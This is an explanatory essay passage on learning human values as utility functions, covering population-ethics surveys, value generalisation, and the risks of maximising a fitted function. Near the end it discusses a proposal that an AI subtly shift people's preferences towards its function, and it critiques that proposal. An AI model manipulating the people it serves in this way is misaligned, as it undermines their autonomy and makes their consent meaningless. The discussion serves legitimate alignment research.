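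Treating the function as a vote also leaves out children and future people. They can't answer a survey, though a policy may affect them more than anyone who can. In decisions about population size, the survey answers may even determine who will exist.

### Can one function hold plural values?

A person can value freedom, health and friendship without reducing them to one thing. This alone doesn't rule out a scoring function, which can have many inputs. Defining the function is difficult if she has no settled rate for trading one value against another, or if the rate changes with the situation.

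In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that a utility function is too limited as a definition of human values. One of his examples is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Another is a test in which children point to one of two trays of treats and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point to the larger pile even though they understand the rule. A function fitted to their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats, though they would presumably disagree. He also objects that a utility function doesn't show how a person's values might change.

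An analyst can partly answer this objection with a response model that separates impulses from values, as Milli does for temptation. But someone first has to decide what counts as an impulse and what counts as a value, and people may disagree about that.

The surveys by Caviola and colleagues show how judgements depend on the question. In one, 474 people considered a world in which everyone felt either as if they were falling in love or as if they were being tortured. On average, they thought that about 75% of its people had to be happy for the world to be worth having. If the two feelings are equally intense, their answer gives suffering three times the weight of happiness.

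Another 369 people considered adding one person to a world and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as neutral. If the world was empty, adding a happy person raised the average rating by 1.64 points and adding an unhappy person lowered it by 1.62. If the world already held 10 billion people with neutral lives, the increase was 0.74 and the decrease was 0.86. The difference in size between the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant in either case.

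A sum that gives suffering three times the weight of happiness doesn't predict this symmetry. A sum also doesn't explain why the same person counts for half as much in a full world. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may think differently about a change than about a final state. Adding the type of question to the function as an input would improve the fit, but the function would then give the same population two values, and a policymaker would have to choose between them.

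### Inferring values from other values

A function that records what people value, but not why, is also hard to apply to new situations. Sotala's example is American law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, however high. When aircraft arrived, this rule would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A function fitted to earlier judgements about land would have favoured the landowners, because it did not record why people wanted control over the space above their homes.

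De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. People care about far more than they ever have a chance to show. He has never met the cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that this cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

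He argues that human values are therefore less of a jumble than they seem. People value many things as means to other things, and an observer can follow those links in both directions. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, she probably wants to avoid flu. If she wants to avoid flu and believes that the vaccine works, she probably wants the vaccine. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

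Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake. Each impact is the expected value that comes through another outcome x if o happens, minus the expected value that comes through x if o doesn't.

Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and not having flu a value of 0. She thinks her chance of catching flu is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without it. The vaccine has a value of −4 − (−10) = 6, even if she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake. If flu disappeared and she knew it, the value would fall to 0. A function that had only learned to give vaccination 6 points would still rank it above not vaccinating.

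This makes some unfamiliar outcomes much easier to judge. Researchers can learn that people would rather not starve without surveying them about every possible catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx thinks it makes learning human values far more practical than researchers usually assume. He contrasts it with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which might conclude that Miriam simply finds being vaccinated rewarding.

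The method requires knowing what people believe as well as what they value. It also raises the question of what to do about false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

People can also keep valuing a means after they no longer need it for its original purpose. Sotala suggests that people come to value things for their own sake because those things led to rewards in the past. A woman who saved money for security may keep saving when she has far more than she could need. To test whether she still values something only as a means, an analyst can ask her to imagine that it no longer serves its purpose. If she still wants it, r(o) isn't zero.

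Even if we knew these links perfectly, we would still have to find the basic values. If people disagree about whether a larger happy population is better for its own sake, there may be no deeper value from which we can infer the answer.

### Extending a function to very large populations

Population ethics is a hard case because researchers want to apply people's judgements to populations that nobody has experienced. Caviola and colleagues tested whether judgements carry over from small populations to large ones.

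The researchers asked 789 Americans to compare pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years. The two were equally happy, or equally unhappy, but one had ten times as many people. The populations compared were 1,000 and 10,000, 1 million and 10 million, and 1 billion and 10 billion. The researchers told participants that neither civilisation would run short of resources, harm its environment or become overpopulated, and they excluded people who didn't accept this.

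On average across the three pairs, participants preferred the larger happy civilisation and the smaller unhappy one. But the preference for more happy people weakened as the numbers grew, and it reversed in the billions, where participants slightly preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

A function fitted only to the smallest pair would therefore have predicted the wrong choice for the largest. It is unclear whether the function or the participants would have been wrong. The participants may have a real limit on how many people they want to exist. Or they may have kept worrying about crowding after agreeing to set it aside, or been unable to picture the difference between 1 billion lives and 10 billion.

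Reinstein summarised two expert evaluations of this research for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews. Reinstein called the research a strong start that needs follow-up work before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's general views. One evaluator had concerns that might apply to any such survey.

Allanson and Robson fitted a function and then extended it. Their 115 UK participants each made 22 decisions about dividing resources between two groups, which determined everyone's health on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups had between 1 million and 50 million people. In 12 of the decisions, one group didn't exist yet, and the participant chose whether to create it. The function was

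W = N^β × (M − τ)

N is the number of people and M is a power mean of their health. A β of 1 means the participant cares about total welfare, and a β of 0 means she cares about the average. τ is a minimum level of health, and adding people below it is bad.

Allanson and Robson estimated each participant's aversion to inequality from the decisions with fixed populations, and then β and τ from the other decisions. They left 36 people out of the main estimates because the model predicted their answers no better than random draws. Of the remaining 79, 63% had a β of 1 and 22% had a β of 0. The most common combination, at 39%, was a β of 1 with no minimum level. Aversion to inequality was very high: the median participant's power mean had a p of about −30, which puts it close to the lowest value being averaged.

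Allanson and Robson then used the fitted functions to test the Repugnant Conclusion. They began with a few people in moderate health and asked whether adding enough people with a health of 1 could produce the best outcome. The answer was no for 53% of participants, so Allanson and Robson concluded that a majority do find the conclusion repugnant.

The formula shows how much this depends on extrapolation. As more people with a health of 1 join, M falls towards 1, so the score approaches N^β × (1 − τ). If β is above 0 and τ is below 1, the score eventually grows without limit and the huge population wins; otherwise it never does. So a participant who cares at all about totals counts as accepting the Repugnant Conclusion if her τ is below 1 and as rejecting it otherwise, and 12 yes-or-no decisions can hardly measure τ that precisely.

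The function also gives strange results for someone with the median p, a β of 1 and a τ of 0. Three people with a health of 40, 50 and 60 score 124. Adding a fourth with a health of 10 cuts the score to 42, although total health rises. Adding a fifth with a health of 1 cuts it to about 5. After that, each extra person with a health of 1 adds about 1 point, so about 120 of them bring the score back above 124. It is hard to imagine anyone valuing populations this way, but these results follow from a formula that predicted the participants' choices better than chance.

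The scale is also a problem because zero was the worst health that participants could imagine, so a life at 1 might not be worth living. Someone could reject a world full of such lives and still accept the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit meant it.

### Maximising a fitted function

A government that gets a strange recommendation from a fitted function can ignore it. In AI, a proposal called *ambitious value learning* would rely on the function much more heavily. It aims to use people's behaviour, including their answers, to learn a utility function good enough for a very capable system to maximise. A system that only imitated people could at best match them. To do better, it has to distinguish their mistakes from their other choices, which requires the right response model.

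Researchers often discuss the proposal as if computing power and data were unlimited. They might even suppose that an AI could observe a person in any simulated world, with false memories of how she got there. These assumptions let them ask whether the right function could be defined in principle. But a person with different memories may have different values, so it isn't clear that the extra data would be about her.

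Predicting human judgements is a lower standard than defining value because the function only has to be accurate for the outcomes that people actually face. A maximiser searches for the outcome with the highest score, which may be nothing like the outcomes in the data.

Suppose the true value of a life is the geometric mean of happiness and freedom, √(happiness × freedom). In every survey question, both are between 4 and 6. The analyst fits the ordinary average, (happiness + freedom)/2. Within this range, the average exceeds the true value by at most about 0.1, so the fit looks excellent.

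A machine then has 10 units of resources to spend. Each unit buys 1.1 points of happiness or 1 point of freedom:

| Plan | Happiness | Freedom | Fitted score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the resources equally | 5.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.24 |
| Spend everything on happiness | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

The machine spends everything on happiness. It gains 0.25 on the fitted function and loses all the true value.

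If a fitted function were never wrong by more than e for any available outcome, the outcome it ranked highest would be at most 2e worse than the best one, because the function could overrate its choice by at most e and underrate the best outcome by at most e. But a small average error on survey questions doesn't establish a maximum error for all the outcomes a powerful system could bring about.

Random errors can mislead a maximiser too. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar outcomes with a true value of 5 and a typical error of 0.1, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones with a true value of 3 and a typical error of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score will typically be about 5.3 among the familiar outcomes and 6.2 among the unfamiliar ones. The maximiser will usually choose an unfamiliar outcome worth 3, because picking the highest score favours outcomes whose value is overestimated.

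One precaution is to keep every function that fits the answers and choose the outcome whose lowest score across those functions is highest. In the example of happiness and freedom, a machine that kept both kinds of average would divide its resources equally, since spending everything on happiness scores 0 under the geometric mean. This works only if the set includes the true function or something close to it. A machine that considered only weighted sums, with positive weights on both happiness and freedom, could still choose a very bad outcome.

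Another suggestion is to learn a person's values in two stages. An AI would first learn how she wants to live while she works out what she values, perhaps with time to think and protection from manipulation. It would then infer her full utility function only from lives that meet those conditions. This is similar to relying on considered judgements, and it assumes that she isn't mistaken about the conditions in which she thinks well.

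### Armstrong's preference synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has proposed a research programme for constructing a utility function from more than people's behaviour. He starts with the mental models people use when they compare situations. A *partial preference* is a comparison of two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong accepts that counting these comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption.

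The construction has several steps:

1. Find the person's partial preferences at a particular time, and how strong each one is. Where she hasn't yet formed one, use a short hypothetical question that is unlikely to lead her towards an answer.
2. Group similar preferences and extend each group to all possible situations. A fear of muggers might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up according to their weights, with less weight for preferences about extreme situations.
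4. Adjust the weights with her *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, such as wanting to be more generous.

Suppose someone gives helping others a weight of 3 and her own comfort a weight of 5. An evening of volunteering adds 1 unit of help and takes away 1 unit of comfort, so it scores 3 − 5 = −2. If her wish to be more generous doubles the weight on helping, the score becomes 6 − 5 = 1, and she should volunteer.

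This addresses Sotala's example of the addict, because the addict's wish not to want the drug can lower the weight on wanting it. It also allows for preferences about what kind of person to be, which Armstrong would combine more cautiously than preferences about the world. He wants the result to be a utility function because he expects it to stay more stable than other kinds of goal if an AI modifies itself.

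Armstrong thinks of the function as something to construct, not a fact to discover, and he doesn't claim that it is the correct morality. The process should remove preferences that depend on false beliefs, but if a person is selfish or bigoted, her function will reflect that. Combining different people's functions is a separate problem.

The second step is probably the hardest. Someone may value happy experiences wherever they occur, but have no idea which computer programs, if any, can have them. One critic objected that extending her preference to all possible worlds would require solving a deep philosophical problem, which standard machine learning can't do. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, but thought the difficulty was working out what a person's concepts refer to.

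He also argues that even a rough approximation could prevent disasters. If an AI considered ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful, people would obviously object, and a very intelligent AI would know this. But an AI that is maximising a flawed function it has already been given can know this and still end contact. The argument works only if the AI is trying to follow the ideal synthesis and treats its current function as a guess about what that synthesis would produce.

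People might also reject the finished function because a machine had told them what they really want, so Armstrong suggests involving them in its construction. He also suggests that, if the function seems safe, the AI could subtly move their preferences towards it. But a person's agreement would then be little evidence that the function fits her values, because the AI would have changed those values to produce the agreement.
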